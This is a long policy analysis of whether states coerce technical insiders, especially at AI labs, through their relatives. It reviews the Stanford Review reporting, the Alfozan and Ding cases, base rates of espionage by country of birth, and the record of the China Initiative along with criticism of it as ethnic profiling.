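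Other states also recruit people over whom they have no leverage. In his 2025 speech, McCallum described six Bulgarians convicted that May of working for Russia, who he said were motivated by money and the thrill of playing spies. Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026) reports him saying a year later that the expulsion of about 1,000 Russian officials from embassies had left Russia reliant on native volunteers and criminal proxies, and that Iran was also using criminals against opponents, Iranian media organisations and Israeli interests in Britain. Setting fire to a warehouse requires no inside access, so these cases are a poor guide to who would steal from a lab, but they do show how much an intelligence service can do without using relatives or passports as leverage.

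The US intelligence community's 2024 threat assessment included "familial intimidation" among the methods that states use against critics and diasporas. According to the Congressional Research Service, the 2025 and 2026 assessments do not discuss transnational repression. An annual summary can drop a subject for many reasons, so the omission is not evidence that the pressure has eased.

### Reporting on Chinese students

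The Stanford Review's investigation comes closest to claiming that China forces technical people abroad to hand over research. Between July 2024 and April 2025, its reporters interviewed more than a dozen professors, students and outside experts, most of them anonymously. They concluded that the Chinese Communist Party was running a widespread intelligence-gathering campaign at Stanford, with AI and robotics among the main targets.

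Turpin's testimony is the most useful in the story because he spoke under his own name and described how the pressure works. He said Chinese authorities have had parents and relatives "brought in for a talk with the ..." so that students would turn over information. He gave no names, dates or number of cases. An anonymous Chinese student said that many Chinese nationals at Stanford have handlers and that this is "a very normal thing". Fox News's coverage of the story included a more detailed list of what students supposedly have to send, most of which a frontier lab would guard closely: internal lab reports, plans for future research, methods, recorded conversations with the professor, and the names of other people on the project.

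Much of the remaining evidence is weaker. One story about a student who admitted meeting a handler came from that student's professor, who told another student, who told the reporters. A faculty member argued that if Chinese students have handlers at Edinburgh, they must have them at Stanford. The article opens with someone who used a fake profile under the name "Charles Chen" to approach students, nearly all of them women researching China. He offered one of them a free trip to Beijing. Experts who helped her thought he was probably a Chinese intelligence agent, but he used inducement, and his targets were useful for their knowledge of China, not of engineering.

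The investigation also presents Chen Song, a visiting researcher whom prosecutors accused of hiding her links to the Chinese military to get a visa, as proof that the Party demands total compliance. The Star's *Chinese spies at Stanford?* (2025) points out that the investigation left out the dismissal of her case. The charge itself was about concealment and did not involve anyone threatening her.

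A South China Morning Post report carried by The Star included several other objections. Rosie Levine of the US-China Education Trust, which runs academic exchanges, thought that anonymous and anecdotal sources made the risk hard to assess and could put all Chinese students under suspicion. Turpin and the Stanford professor Larry Diamond, both named sources in the investigation, signed a letter to the newspaper with Matthew Pottinger, another former White House official. They warned that calling too many things espionage "risks flawed prosecutions". Stanford University promised in its *Statement in response to Stanford Review article* (2025) to look into the reports, and said it had contacted federal law enforcement. It also distinguished the Party from Chinese students and staff.

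Dennis Wilder, a former CIA officer now at Georgetown University, accepted that Chinese students have a real fear of classmates who watch them for the embassy, but said this "doesn't mean those students are spies". Diamond gave the Stanford Review evidence of this watching, describing students who had praised the Dalai Lama or criticised China and then heard that their families could get into trouble. These cases follow the same pattern as those of dissidents. They show that pressure through families reaches ordinary students in California, which the Freedom House figures cannot show, but the students were being pressed to keep silent.

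Wilder also argued that open campuses have few secrets worth stealing. That is largely true of a university like Stanford, which does no classified or secret research, but it is not true of a frontier lab, which has many.

Mahmood (2026), in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, later gave Congress a much firmer version of this account. Testifying for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, he said that China's intelligence law leaves Chinese AI researchers "little choice but to comply" and that Chinese spies are known to put immense pressure on nationals who do research abroad. His only source for the pressure is The Stanford Review, so the testimony adds no evidence of its own, though readers might mistake the two for independent sources. The Stanford Review also doesn't entirely support "little choice", since one of its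 experts described students who resist by handing over the bare minimum.

The public evidence that states coerce engineers into giving up technology consists of Turpin's general description and a few anonymous interviews at one university. None of it identifies an AI lab employee whom a state pressured through relatives. Victims have strong reasons to keep quiet, and a coerced insider who succeeded would go unreported. The true number of cases could therefore be well above zero, but any estimate of the rate would be a guess.

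### Passport or parents?

If a state applies pressure through relatives, property and visits, then a passport is the wrong thing for an employer to check. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argues instead that the only prudent course is to treat all Chinese citizens as potential intelligence collectors, because outsiders cannot know which people the Party has ordered to spy. But outsiders cannot know this about naturalised Americans with parents in China either, so the same reasoning would apply to them.

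A state has some extra leverage over a researcher who is still its citizen. She depends on it for official papers, and if she is in the United States on a visa, she needs them to keep her job. If police detain her on a visit home, American diplomats have no right to see her, whereas they can at least ask to see a naturalised American who entered on her US passport. She can also lose her right to live in the United States and have to return home, which cannot normally happen to an American.

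Three invented engineers, all with the same access to model weights, show how much depends on the measure.

| Engineer | Status | What China can reach | By passport | By ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mei | Born in Shanghai, US citizen since 2019 | Both parents, a flat she owns with them, a visit every spring | No concern | Highest |
| Jun | Chinese citizen on a US work visa | His passport, which expires in 14 months | Highest | Lowest |
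| Daniel | Born in Ohio, no Chinese ancestry | His wife's parents and brother in Chengdu | No concern | Middle |

An officer who wanted Mei's help could send police to her parents this week, and could wait for her at the airport in spring. Jun's parents and sister live in Vancouver, and he has no plans to go back. The consulate can refuse to renew his passport, which would be serious but would take more than a year to hurt him. In that time he could tell his employer and find a lawyer, and nobody he loves would be in danger. The officer would have to pressure Daniel through his wife, which is clumsy. Even so, her brother's safety might matter more to Daniel than a passport would to Jun, though someone could reasonably judge the passport to be the stronger threat.

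Now suppose that the grandmother who raised Jun still lives in Hefei. He moves from the bottom of the ranking to somewhere near Mei, and arguably above her, because the officer can both threaten his grandmother and delay his passport, and Jun would have no American consul to help him if he flew home to see her. When two people have equal ties to China, the citizen is easier to pressure. This is the best argument for paying some attention to citizenship, and it applies to a great many people, because most Chinese citizens abroad have someone like Jun's grandmother at home. A rule based on passports would cover them, but it would also cover Jun as first described, over whom China has little hold, and it would miss Mei and Daniel.

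Family ties are a better measure of leverage than a passport, but they are harder to check because only the engineer really knows how strong they are. Mei may speak to her parents every day or may not have forgiven them for an old grievance, and an officer in Shanghai could easily misjudge which. Even a strong tie doesn't determine what she would do. She might give in at once, or she might go straight to the FBI because she knows that the first demand won't be the last.

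## What do the known insider cases show?

Mei, Jun and Daniel are invented, and in each case an officer could threaten someone they love. In the public insider cases, prosecutors and employers mostly describe job offers, payments and start-ups instead of threats. In the two best-known AI cases, the evidence that a foreign state was involved looks weaker now than when they were first reported.

### The recording device at OpenAI

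Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen, joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. The FBI arrested him on 9 October 2026. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), he hid a recorder in a conference room where executives discussed unpublished research, product plans and dealings with the government. He is charged with intercepting oral communications, not espionage. He has pleaded not guilty, and jury selection is due to start on 20 January.

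*An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, 2026), a Washington Post report, describes a graduate of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had worked at Meta, held a green card and had lived in the United States for more than a decade. A rule that applied only to "foreign persons" would not have covered him, because he held a green card.

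He had a mid-level job and no authority to enter the conference room. OpenAI said in October that it had no indication he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. If the charge is true, he sought information well above his level of access, and sorting staff by their authorized access would not have marked him as a high risk.

Alfozan's alleged link to a state comes mainly from the prosecutors' memo asking the court to detain him. ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) reports that, according to the memo, he exchanged frequent messages in 2025 and 2026 with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family. The royal told him about a new Saudi AI initiative, repeatedly tried to recruit him, and wrote in May that "Saudi needs you more" than America did. Alfozan agreed, but said he would not leave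 OpenAI until his stock vested. He was due to fly to Saudi Arabia on a one-way ticket three days after the arrest, on parental leave. Prosecutors say a Saudi military official then paid for his family's flight out.

If all of that is true, it looks like he was induced by a job and an appeal to loyalty. Nothing in the reported filings suggests that anyone threatened him or his relatives. But the quoted messages are about changing employers, which is legal, and nobody in them asks him to record anything. The flight payment came after the arrest. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports that the Saudi consulate offered to cover his entire bond, evidently also after the arrest. Saudi officials clearly cared what happened to him, but that doesn't establish that any of them knew about the device beforehand.

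Alfozan had talked publicly about his loyalties. In a podcast interview a month before the arrest, he recalled Mohammed bin Salman, now crown prince, advising young Saudis in Silicon Valley in 2016 to learn at the best companies and take their expertise home. Vartabedian (2026), in *OpenAI engineer arrested by FBI for allegedly bugging conference room*, adds that a Riyadh venture capital firm listed him as a partner. Many governments also advise their emigrants to bring their expertise home, and following that advice is not a crime.

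The case for espionage has not advanced much since October. Investigators were then considering an economic espionage charge, according to EconoTimes' *FBI Weighs Additional Economic Espionage Charge in OpenAI Recorder Case* (2026), but no report says they have filed one. On 19 October, Judge Alex Tse found that the Saudi engineer posed a "significant" flight risk, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). On 24 November, Tse released him on a $1 million bond, half of it guaranteed by three old friends. Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) quotes Tse as saying, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now."

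That remark is a poor predictor of the verdict, because a bail hearing is mostly about whether the defendant will return to court. The two sides' November filings are more informative. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) quotes the defence as saying that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft or of work as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors answered that their investigation is not over. They say they found dozens of recordings of OpenAI conversations from September on his computer, many of which touch on what may be trade secrets. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*, reports that they also accuse him of uploading files and photographing confidential ones. These allegations don't contradict OpenAI's October statement, which covered only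 weights, code and customer data. If the recordings are what prosecutors say they are, they are strong evidence on the charge he faces, but they don't show whom he made them for.

The argument about foreign staff began before most of this was known. The Washington Post reported that the government had not said whether Alfozan acted alone. In extracts in Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026), an unnamed Middle East expert thought the Saudi government was almost certainly involved, reasoning that nobody does such a thing without getting paid. This is a guess about motive, and it overlooks people who steal for their own businesses.

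Palmer Luckey, who runs the weapons maker Anduril, and the investor Shaun Maguire used the arrest to revive their argument that the industry should focus on hiring US citizens. In April, Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI's national security team had proposed nearly the reverse, a faster path to citizenship for foreign hires. Both proposals rely heavily on citizenship. A citizens-only rule would have kept Alfozan out, but faster naturalisation would have made him an American without changing his friendships in Riyadh.

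### Linwei Ding and the missing state

Google hired Linwei (Leon) Ding, a Chinese citizen, in 2019 to work on the software of its AI data centres. In January 2026 a jury took three hours to convict him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The US Department of Justice announced in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* that he had stolen the trade secrets "for the benefit of the People's Republic of China". On 20 August, before sentencing, Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted him of all seven espionage counts and let the theft counts stand.

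Much of the difficulty was timing, because prosecutors had to tie the thefts to a benefit for the Chinese government. The charges covered files that Ding took between May 2022 and April 2023, but the evidence of his interest in working with Chinese state bodies dated from September 2023 onwards. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reported that, before the ruling, Chhabria told prosecutors they had never linked the two. In his decision, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he found no indication that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. The evidence suggested only that Ding later developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

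That phrase describes someone trying to sell to a customer, and the prosecution gave a similar account of Ding's motive. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* reports that a prosecutor told the jury Ding took more documents whenever potential investors in China asked for technical detail. He had founded a company there, and he applied to a government talent programme, which offers money and status to experts who bring their skills to China. The programme is an inducement, but Ding seems to have wanted a business first and sought state support afterwards.

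On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) also reports two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution. He had faced up to 10 years on each theft count and 15 on each espionage count, according to The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. By the government's count, he took 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages. The partial reversal removes the only conviction that tied an AI engineer's theft to the Chinese state, but it should not reassure labs, because Google lost the same material whatever his motive was.

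Prosecutors have struggled to prove the same link elsewhere. A judge acquitted the Chinese chipmaker Fujian Jinhua of economic espionage (Daily Journal, *Chinese chipmaker acquitted of economic espionage*). In July 2026 the Justice Department dropped its 15-year-old case against the Chinese steel group Pangang (Sidley, *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*). Prosecutors did win a related case against Walter Liew, a Malaysian-born American who was sentenced to 15 years in 2014 for selling DuPont's pigment technology to Chinese state companies. Robert Maegerle, an American who had retired from DuPont, was one of the people who supplied him with the know-how.

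### What recruiters offered

The clearest example of a state running insiders at an American technology company comes from Twitter. Fortune (2019) reported that two former employees were charged with passing user information to Saudi Arabia. Ali Alzabarah, a Saudi citizen, was an engineer. According to the complaint, as quoted by Brewminate, he looked at the data of more than 6,000 users in 2015, including well-known critics of the Saudi government. Ahmad Abouammo, a US citizen, managed media partnerships.

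Abouammo acted for money, and The Center Square puts his payment at $300,000. A jury convicted him in 2022 of acting as an unregistered foreign agent, among other offences, and he was sentenced to three and a half years. An appeals court upheld the conviction in 2024 but ordered a new sentence, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Twitter Staffer Gets Sentence Thrown Out in Saudi Spying Case* (2024). In June 2026 the Supreme Court overturned his obstruction conviction because prosecutors had tried that count in the wrong district. The ruling did not affect his foreign-agent conviction, according to Internazionale's *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee’s obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case* (2026).

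Alzabarah fled, and MIT Technology Review's *Two former Twitter employees have been charged with spying for Saudi Arabia* reported that he was thought to be in Saudi Arabia. The complaint alleges that an intermediary recruited him, but no court has heard his side. If any of these cases involved compulsion, his is a plausible candidate, because he was a Saudi citizen whose government wanted the names of its critics, and a request from such a government can carry an unstated threat.

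Xu Yanjun's case is unusual because the defendant was the recruiter, an officer in the Jiangsu branch of China's Ministry of State Security who cultivated aviation engineers. In 2017, according to the US Justice Department, he arranged for a Chinese-born engineer at GE Aviation to give a paid talk at a university in Nanjing, and later asked him for technical information. By then GE and the FBI knew about the contact, and the engineer was cooperating with them. Xu travelled to Belgium for a meeting in 2018, and police there arrested him. An Ohio court sentenced him to 20 years in 2022, and he returned to China in a prisoner exchange two years later.

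Xu's service could presumably have sent police to an engineer's relatives, but he began with flattery and a fee of a few thousand dollars. He also ran Ji Chaoqun, a Chinese student in Chicago, who collected background reports for him on eight people born in China or Taiwan and settled in the United States, several of whom worked for defence contractors. Xu evidently cared about origin and access, and he didn't exclude people with American passports. A US court sentenced Ji to eight years for acting as a Chinese agent, and he went home in the same exchange.

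### Thefts without a state, and cases outside AI

In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI filed a civil suit against a former engineer, Xuechen Li. It alleged that he took confidential files about its chatbot Grok after accepting a job at OpenAI and selling about $7 million of xAI stock. A judge temporarily barred him from generative-AI work for competitors. xAI named an American rival as the beneficiary and mentioned no foreign state, and its claims don't depend on Li's nationality. If the allegations are true, his motive was much like Ding's.

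Two cases from American defence work involve naturalised citizens. California Insider's *Ex-Google Engineer Convicted of Stealing AI Infrastructure Secrets for Chinese Ventures* reports that Chenguang Gong received 46 months in prison for stealing trade secrets about detecting nuclear missiles. Gong, who became a US citizen in 2011, had applied to Chinese talent programmes. The Independent's *Former Navy sailor sentenced to 16 years for selling information about ships* (2026) reports that Jinchao Wei, a sailor born in China, received 200 months for selling ship manuals to a Chinese intelligence officer. At an early hearing, a prosecutor said that Wei's mother had encouraged him because it might later help him get a job with the Chinese government. His family therefore influenced him through her encouragement, not through any threat to her.

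No prosecution of an insider at a British AI lab appears to be public. The nearest recent British case is Daniel Khalife, a soldier in an army communications unit who was born in London to an Iranian mother. He approached Iranian intelligence as a teenager and collected cash from it. He said he had wanted to be a double agent, but the jury did not believe him, and in 2025 he was sentenced to 14 years and three months. He told the court that a superior had said his mother's background would keep him from the highest level of security vetting. His account suggests that excluding people because of their descent can leave an insider with a grievance, though that doesn't excuse what he did.

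| Person | Nationality and status | Access | State contact | Motive | Charge and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alfozan | Saudi; green card | OpenAI engineer | Alleged job offers from a Saudi royal | Unresolved | Interception; pleaded not guilty |
| Ding | Chinese citizen | Google's AI data-centre designs | Talent-programme application | Private gain | Trade-secret theft; one day under a year |
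| Alzabarah | Saudi citizen | Twitter user data | Alleged intermediary | Alleged inducement | Foreign-agent charge; fled |
| Abouammo | US citizen | Twitter user data | Saudi official | Payment | Foreign agent, fraud; 3½ years, sentence later reopened |
| GE engineer | Born in China | Jet-engine technology | Chinese intelligence officer | Paid talk | None; helped the FBI |
| Li | Not relevant to the claims | xAI engineer | None alleged | Alleged private gain | Civil suit; temporary order |
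| Gong | Naturalised American, born in China | Missile-detection designs | Talent-programme applications | Private gain | Trade-secret theft; 46 months |
| Wei | Naturalised American, born in China | Warship manuals | Chinese intelligence officer | Payment | Espionage; 200 months |
| Khalife | British, Iranian mother | Army communications | He approached Iran | Volunteered, took cash | Official-secrets and terrorism offences; 14¼ years |

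None of the nine cases shows compulsion. A state offered or paid a reward in four of them, counting the allegation against Alzabarah. Ding, Gong and allegedly Li acted for private gain, though the talent programmes make private gain hard to distinguish from inducement. Khalife volunteered, and Alfozan's motive is unknown. Coercion was also rare in Katherine Herbig's older studies for the US Defense Department, which include it among the motives of Americans who have spied against their own country since 1947.

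The nine cases are a small sample, and a biased one because they were chosen for their fame. Even if they were a random sample, finding no compulsion in any of them would be compatible with compulsion in more than a quarter of all insider cases.

### Base rates by country of birth

The fullest count of spies by origin is Alex Nowrasteh's *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (2021), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favours immigration. He found 1,485 people identified as having committed espionage or related crimes in the United States between 1990 and 2019. Of these, 890 were foreign-born, 583 were native-born, and 12 were of unknown origin. People born in China, Mexico, Iran, Taiwan and Russia made up about 35 percent. Mexico is probably on the list because of related offences such as illegal arms exports, which have little to do with stealing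 a company's research. Companies were the victims in only about one case in six.

Nowrasteh put the yearly chance that a native-born American would spy and be identified at one in 13.1 million, and the chance for a foreign-born person at one in 2.2 million. The second figure doesn't obviously follow from his totals. The foreign-born population averaged roughly 34 million over those three decades, so 890 spies would give a yearly chance of about one in 1.1 million. He must have used a different denominator or a narrower count. The foreign-born rate is about six times the native-born rate on his figures and eleven times on the cruder calculation, but on either, nearly everyone in both groups is innocent.

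These rates are a poor guide to a frontier lab, because most people in any country have no access to valuable secrets. If foreign-born lab staff were a thousand times more likely than other immigrants to spy and be caught, Nowrasteh's rate would rise to one in 2,200 a year, and a lab with 1,100 foreign-born employees could expect a case every two years. If they were only ten times more likely, the lab could expect one every 200 years. Nobody has measured the actual multiplier. It would be high for American-born staff too, so the sixfold gap may not hold inside a lab.

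The gap also depends on where investigators look. According to California Insider, the FBI director said in 2020 that the bureau was opening a China-related counterintelligence case about every ten hours, and that nearly half of its active cases concerned China. Investigators who scrutinize one group more closely will find more of its spies, even if spying is equally common in other groups. But this seems unlikely to explain the whole gap, since foreign services do recruit among their own emigrants, as Xu did.

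A newer list, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, records 224 reported instances of Chinese espionage against the United States from 2000 to early 2023. About a tenth involved people who were not Chinese, usually Americans whom Chinese officials had recruited. The list can't supply a base rate because it covers one state, counts incidents instead of people, and includes a lot of hacking from abroad.

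### Insiders who never reach a court

Convictions cover only people who were caught, and people motivated by greed are probably easier to catch. Ding had to pitch investors and run a company, and Abouammo had to account for $300,000. An engineer who hands over one file because police have visited her mother would have no new money or company to draw attention, and she would have strong reason to stay quiet.

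To illustrate how far this could distort the record, suppose there are 20 insiders motivated by greed and 20 who were coerced, and investigators catch ten of the first group and one of the second. Anyone counting convictions would then find ten cases of greed and one of compulsion, and conclude that compulsion is rare. Someone who refuses a threat and reports it may also leave no public trace, because there is no insider to charge.

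A defendant whose relatives were under threat would have a strong reason to tell the judge, because doing so could shorten their sentence. None of the convicted people in the table appears to have done this, although someone who feared for a parent might prefer prison to speaking up. The cases are fairly good evidence that the insiders who were caught were seldom coerced, but we can infer little from them about insiders who were not caught.

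The same gap lets people claim almost anything. After Alfozan's arrest, an unnamed former CIA official told CNBC, as quoted by Slashdot, that the case was "probably the tip of the iceberg". He may be right, but he was relying on information that isn't public. The security services could reduce the uncertainty, without exposing anyone, by publishing how many technology employees report an approach each year and how many of those approaches involve a threat to relatives. Neither the FBI nor MI5 appears to publish such a count.

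## What did the China Initiative find, and was it ethnic profiling?

The China Initiative was the US Justice Department's name, from November 2018 to February 2022, for its cases on economic espionage and related offences linked to China. The department pressed prosecutors across the country to bring more of these cases, so the initiative came closer to a systematic search for insiders than any list of famous cases. If China regularly forced researchers in the United States to hand over technology, a search on this scale should have found some of those researchers.

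### How the programme began

The statute behind the China Initiative was the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which made trade-secret theft and economic espionage federal offences. *Red Scare?* (Fang and Li, 2021) reports that American policymakers at the time worried most about France, whose secret service chief had been blunt about wanting American economic secrets.

Prosecutors' focus moved to China long before the Initiative began. Kim (2021), in *Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions*, found that people of Chinese descent were 16 percent of those charged under the Act up to 2008 and a majority from 2009 onwards. Kim, a lawyer, carried out the study with the Committee of 100, an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans.

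Jeff Sessions, then attorney general, launched the Initiative on 1 November 2018, saying "Enough is enough" (Lewis, *Criminalizing China*). The same day, he announced charges against Fujian Jinhua, a chipmaker that a judge later acquitted. Sessions promised to identify the most important trade-secret cases and give them enough resources. The department also wanted a strategy for "non-traditional collectors", by which it meant researchers in laboratories and universities whom China had co-opted into transferring technology. Academics were therefore a target from the beginning, though most early publicity was about stolen trade secrets.

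The Justice Department never published a definition of a China Initiative case. Lewis notes that its March 2020 information sheet listed 39 "China-related" examples going back to April 2018, seven months before the initiative's launch. She also describes a marked increase in FBI investigations, from about a thousand in February 2020 to more than 2,000 in June. But the FBI director's first figure covered attempted technology theft, while the second covered any investigation that linked back to the Chinese government.

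### From trade secrets to grant forms

Only 3 percent of the Economic Espionage Act cases in Kim's study involved theft from academic or government research institutions. Kim's explanation is that academics make their careers by publishing, so they have few secrets to steal.

The researchers charged had ties to China that they had not always declared. Some held second posts at Chinese universities or had joined the Thousand Talents Plan, a Chinese government talent programme. A scientist who conceals such a tie when applying for a federal grant may be guilty of fraud or making a false statement, and prosecutors don't have to show that any technology left the country. MIT Technology Review examined the Initiative's cases in December 2021 and found 23 about this kind of disclosure and 19 that included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act.

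Carol Lam, a former US attorney, blames the way such programmes reward prosecutors. In a commentary published with Kim's study, she recalls earlier initiatives that went wrong in the same way. A campaign against major bank fraud ended up counting small thefts by tellers, and one against false immigration documents caught nannies returning from a weekend with their families in Mexico. For the China Initiative, a senior official told US attorneys that one case each would be great and two very impressive. Lam thinks targets like these push prosecutors to stretch weak evidence. Her explanation is easier to believe than one that requires hundreds of bigoted officials, because it doesn't depend on racial hostility.

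The National Institutes of Health had sent universities letters about professors with undeclared foreign ties. In 2020 Andrew Lelling, the US attorney in Massachusetts and a member of the Initiative's steering committee, welcomed the letters' effect because "you want a little bit of fear out there". He changed his mind after he left office. Scientific American's *The Controversial China Initiative Is Ending, and Researchers Are Relieved* quotes him writing that the Initiative had "drifted" and in some ways "lost its focus".

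Many inquiries never reached a court. Randy Katz, a former vice chancellor for research at Berkeley, describes one in another of the commentaries. A federal agency suspected a Chinese-born professor there because of the number of papers the professor had written with colleagues in China. Katz investigated and concluded that the joint work was separate from the work funded by American grants. The agency was not persuaded, and the professor agreed not to apply for funding for a time. Nobody charged the professor, so the episode does not appear in any count of cases.

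### What happened to the defendants

MIT Technology Review found 77 China Initiative cases with more than 150 defendants, including companies and institutions. Of the 148 individual defendants, 130, or nearly 90 percent, were of Chinese heritage. *Criminalizing China to Criminalizing the Chinese* (Yu, 2024) also counts 148 individuals. Only 40 of them, about a quarter, had pleaded guilty or been convicted at trial, and critics often cite that rate as proof that the programme failed.

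The conviction rate is misleading because charges were still pending against 95 of the 148 defendants. American courts could not try 71 of those 95, because nobody knew where they were or the United States could not extradite them. Prosecutors often charge foreign hackers to expose an operation, with little hope of an arrest. Of the 53 people whose cases had ended, prosecutors had convicted 40, or 75 percent. That is still a weak record, since federal prosecutors normally convict about 90 percent of defendants.

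No published count appears to cover the final outcomes of all 148 people. The best-known academic cases have concluded, several of them badly for the government.

Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was born in China and is a US citizen. In January 2021 prosecutors accused him of hiding Chinese ties in a grant application, failing to report a foreign bank account and lying to a federal agent. They did not accuse him of stealing anything, but Chen said he was treated like a spy. Lelling said at the time that the problem was lying about the collaboration, not the collaboration itself. Lam doubts this, because the head of the FBI's Boston office used the same occasion to warn about Chinese students stealing intellectual property and about Party propaganda on campuses, most of which had nothing to do with Chen. Prosecutors dropped the case a year later,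 after Department of Energy officials told them that Chen had not been obliged to disclose the positions in question.

Anming Hu, a Canadian citizen born in China, researched nanotechnology at the University of Tennessee. Prosecutors said he had concealed a post at a Beijing university to get money from NASA, which US law bars from funding joint work with China. The University of Tennessee knew about the post. At the trial, an FBI agent admitted that he had given the university false information linking Hu to the Chinese military. The jury could not agree on a verdict, and in September 2021 the judge acquitted Hu on every count, finding that no reasonable jury could have convicted him.

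A jury convicted Feng Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, on four counts in April 2022. The trial judge overturned three of them, and an appeals court threw out the last in 2024 because his omission had not mattered to any decision about funding.

The conviction of Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist born in the United States, did stand. A jury found in December 2021 that he had lied to federal investigators about his part in the Thousand Talents Plan and had left Chinese income off his tax returns. His contract was worth up to $50,000 a month. He served two days in jail and six months of home confinement.

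Prosecutors did better when a company had lost something valuable. Xiaorong You, a naturalised American born in China, worked as a chemist for Coca-Cola and then for Eastman Chemical. She took formulas for the coatings inside drink cans, which had cost their owners nearly $120 million to develop, and planned to use them in a venture with a Chinese company. She also applied for Thousand Talents money. A jury convicted her of economic espionage and trade-secret theft in 2021, and she received 14 years. An appeals court upheld the convictions in 2023 but told the trial judge to reconsider the sentence. Her case shows that some thefts were real, and that the collapse of the grant cases is weak evidence about how often companies lose secrets to China.

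### What the cases can show about compulsion

The public accounts of these five cases do not describe Chinese officials threatening the defendant or a relative. Where they describe what China did, it offered posts, research money and prestige. In Hu's case, the best-documented pressure came from the FBI, whose agent testified that he had tried to get Hu to spy for the United States.

The charges were unlikely to reveal coercion. To convict someone over a grant form, prosecutors must prove that the person knowingly left out something that mattered. They don't need to ask what China wanted or how it got the person's help. Even in a theft case, they don't need to explain why the defendant agreed. The FBI had more than 2,000 China-related investigations open at one point and the Initiative produced 77 known cases, so most of what the investigators learned has never become public.

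The department did, however, bring charges when it found China threatening families for another purpose. Matthew Olsen, who ran its National Security Division from late 2021, described Operation Fox Hunt, China's campaign to force fugitives and dissidents to return, in *Countering Nation-State Threats* (Olsen, 2022). Chinese agents had threatened one victim's daughter over social media, and the department charged nine people in connection with the campaign. Officials who publicised those threats would surely have publicised a researcher whom China had forced to steal, if they had found one they could safely name. The absence of such a case is therefore some evidence that China did not usually coerce the academics and corporate scientists whom the FBI examined.

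The China Initiative is a poor guide to today's AI labs because it ended nine months before the release of ChatGPT, and few people outside the field had heard of model weights then.

### The charge of profiling

Critics say that the programme made ancestry a reason for suspicion. Wu (2021), who helps run the civil-rights group APA Justice, calls "non-traditional collectors" a xenophobic label and says that officials promoted it with "dramatic but misleading data". Lewis argues that putting "China" in the programme's name makes a defendant's connection to the country look like part of the reason for prosecution and punishment, when the department's own principles require it to judge what the individual did. Congressman Ted Lieu said that prosecutors would not have charged Hu if his last name had been Smith.

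One of the figures Wu has in mind is the department's statement that about 80 percent of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state. Kim found that only 46 percent of defendants under the Act were accused of stealing for people or organisations in China, while 42 percent were accused of stealing for Americans. MIT Technology Review pointed out in September 2021 that this was far below the official figures. Both numbers can be right, because the department's figure covers only economic espionage, the rarer of the Act's two offences, and only 31 of Kim's 276 defendants faced that charge. The department's figure misleads mainly when people take it to describe trade-secret theft in general.

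The figure of nearly 90 percent Chinese heritage is also weaker evidence of ethnic profiling than it seems, because it includes officers and hackers in China. A programme about China will charge such people, and nobody would call that profiling. Excluding the 71 defendants beyond American reach leaves 77 people, of whom at least 59, or 77 percent, were of Chinese heritage. That minimum assumes that all 71 were of Chinese heritage. Judging whether the share is too high would require knowing who else had undeclared ties to China, and nobody has that information.

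### Kim's comparison of defendants

The critics' best-known numbers come from Kim's study of 190 cases brought under the Economic Espionage Act between 1996 and 2020. He compared how courts and prosecutors treated the 276 individual defendants.

Court records don't usually state a defendant's race, so Kim inferred it from names. Several people classified each name, and they searched Google and Facebook when one, such as Lee or Park, could belong to more than one group. They counted 137 Western names, including Hispanic and Eastern European ones, 104 Chinese names, 25 other Asian names and ten others. Kim treated defendants as US citizens unless an indictment or press release identified them as foreign.

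| | Western names | All Asian names | Chinese names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not convicted, or convicted only of a false statement or similar offence | 11% | 26% | 25% |
| Received a summons instead of being arrested | 62% | 31% | 22% |
| Denied bail | 1.6% | 7.5% | 8.2% |
| Sent to prison if convicted | 51% | 75% | 80% |
| Average sentence if convicted | 12 months | 23 months | 27 months |
| Department issued a press release | 51% | 80% | 83% |

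The first row matters most because Kim reads it as a measure of possible false accusation. The rate was 33 percent among defendants of Asian descent whom he coded as US citizens. This is the source of the claim that one in three Asian Americans accused of spying may have been innocent. Kim accepts that an acquittal or a dropped charge doesn't prove innocence, since a judge may have excluded key evidence, but some headline versions of his finding leave out this caveat.

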